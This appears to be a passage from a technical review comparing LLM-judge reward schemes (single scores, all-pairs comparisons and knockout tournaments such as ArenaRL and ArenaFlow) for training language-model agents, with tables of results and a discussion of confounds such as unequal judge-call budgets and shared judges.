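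Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, had a judge score the same answers from language-model agents repeatedly. In the example they report, the scores for one answer varied about as much as the scores of different answers. Their method replaces scores with a knockout tournament between the answers. The judge first compares each answer with a reference answer to set the seeding. The best answer gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest get evenly spaced rewards in between.

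Ranks alone don't remove the amplification, because they are spread evenly even when all the answers are equally good. The method helps only if the judge compares answers more reliably than it scores them, which the results suggest it does. On travel planning, the model trained with the tournament beat a reference answer in 41.8% of cases, while GRPO, which trains on single scores, left the win rate at the starting model's 16.4%. On a set of writing tasks, GRPO raised the average score from 72.2 to 73.6, and the tournament raised it to 80.3.

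However, the judge that compared answers was also given the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge that scored them was given only the final answer. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same group, includes a better-controlled test. Its GRPO and Pref-GRPO runs started from the same model and used the same judge, which was given only the final answers. Pref-GRPO compares every pair of answers in a group and uses each answer's share of wins as its reward.

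| Training reward | Travel plans, wins | Research reports, wins | Valid reports | DeepResearch Bench | Judge calls per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores (GRPO) | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 28.6 | 128 |
| All pairs (Pref-GRPO) | 32.2% | 47.3% | 96% | 34.1 | 960 |
| Tournament (ArenaRL) | 35.9% | 54.7% | 99% | 37.6 | 240 |
| Tournament with explanations (ArenaFlow) | 55.4% | 69.1% | 99% | 43.2 | 248 |

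The win rates for research reports count only valid reports, which hides much of the difference between GRPO and Pref-GRPO. If invalid reports count as losses, GRPO won roughly 4% of the time and Pref-GRPO about 45%.

Qwen3-Max, one of the two test judges, was also the judge during training, which weakens both columns of win rates as evidence. DeepResearch Bench is a more independent test, because a model that had no part in the training scored the reports. Pref-GRPO still led there by 5.5 points. This lead looks smaller than the lead in win rates, but the different judge, the different measure or the harder tasks could each explain that.

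The methods also used unequal numbers of judge calls. With groups of 16, comparing every pair, as Pref-GRPO does, takes 120 calls, against 16 for single scores. *RewardAnything* (2025) raises the same objection, noting that even a group of 10 needs 45 comparisons. With 120 calls, a designer could have scored every answer seven times and averaged the results. This would cut the judge's random error to about 38% of its size but would not reduce consistent biases, such as favoring long answers. Testing Pref-GRPO against averaged scores would show how much of its advantage comes from comparing answers and how much from calling the judge more often. The tournament reduces the imbalance but still uses nearly twice as many calls as single scores.

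In ArenaFlow, shown in the last row of the table, the judge also identifies the steps that decided each comparison, and those steps can receive up to twice the usual credit. The judge also records reusable strategies that the agent can look up in later tasks. Without the extra credit for decisive steps, the win rate on travel plans fell from 55.4% to 48.6%, and without the stored strategies it fell to 41.2%. Most of the improvement over ArenaRL therefore came from the judge's explanations, which a judge who gave scores could also supply.

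Some researchers prefer to score each answer separately. *PaTaRM* (2025) notes that judging answers in pairs can make training less stable, and it uses comparisons to train a judge that gives these single scores.

None of these tasks had an answer that a program could check, so the results don't show that comparisons would beat such a check. The closest evidence comes from HERON's coding test, where comparisons that a program derived from ranked signals did only slightly better than the best hand-written reward.

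### Results by condition

Sorted by the state of the existing score, the experiments look less contradictory than they do side by side.

| Existing score | Result | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Learned rewards matched it on many simpler robot tasks and fell short on several harder ones | The score was also the measure of success |
| Late or rare | Human comparisons beat the score on *Enduro* | One human run, and another algorithm did as well with the score |
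| Noisy | Pairwise judging beat single scores for travel plans, research reports and writing | More calls to the judge, and partly the same judge in the test |
| None that is adequate | People taught robots to do backflips and to jump with both legs | No hand-written reward with equal effort to compete against |

When the score is reliable, a learned reward usually matches it at best. On Lunar Lander, for instance, rewards fitted with Soft-TAC trained worse policies than the hand-written reward did. Learned rewards have sometimes done better, as in the 1,400-comparison result, but only by a small margin. Some benchmark scores that look reliable may not be, as the human ratings in the BIRD study showed. Experiments that measure success by such a score can't detect this problem.

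For tasks where scores arrive late, the *Enduro* result compares human guidance with no guidance. A designer would also want to know how learning from human comparisons performs against return decomposition, which needs no labellers. Both methods would need to be tested with the same learning algorithm and number of episodes.

In the experiments on noisy scores, the noise comes from a judge who gives different marks to the same answer. Asking that judge to compare two answers produces a new judgement, which can be more accurate than the marks. The experiments provide little evidence about scores that vary because of chance in the task. In the card game, for example, a judge who sees only the outcome would reward luck just as the score does.
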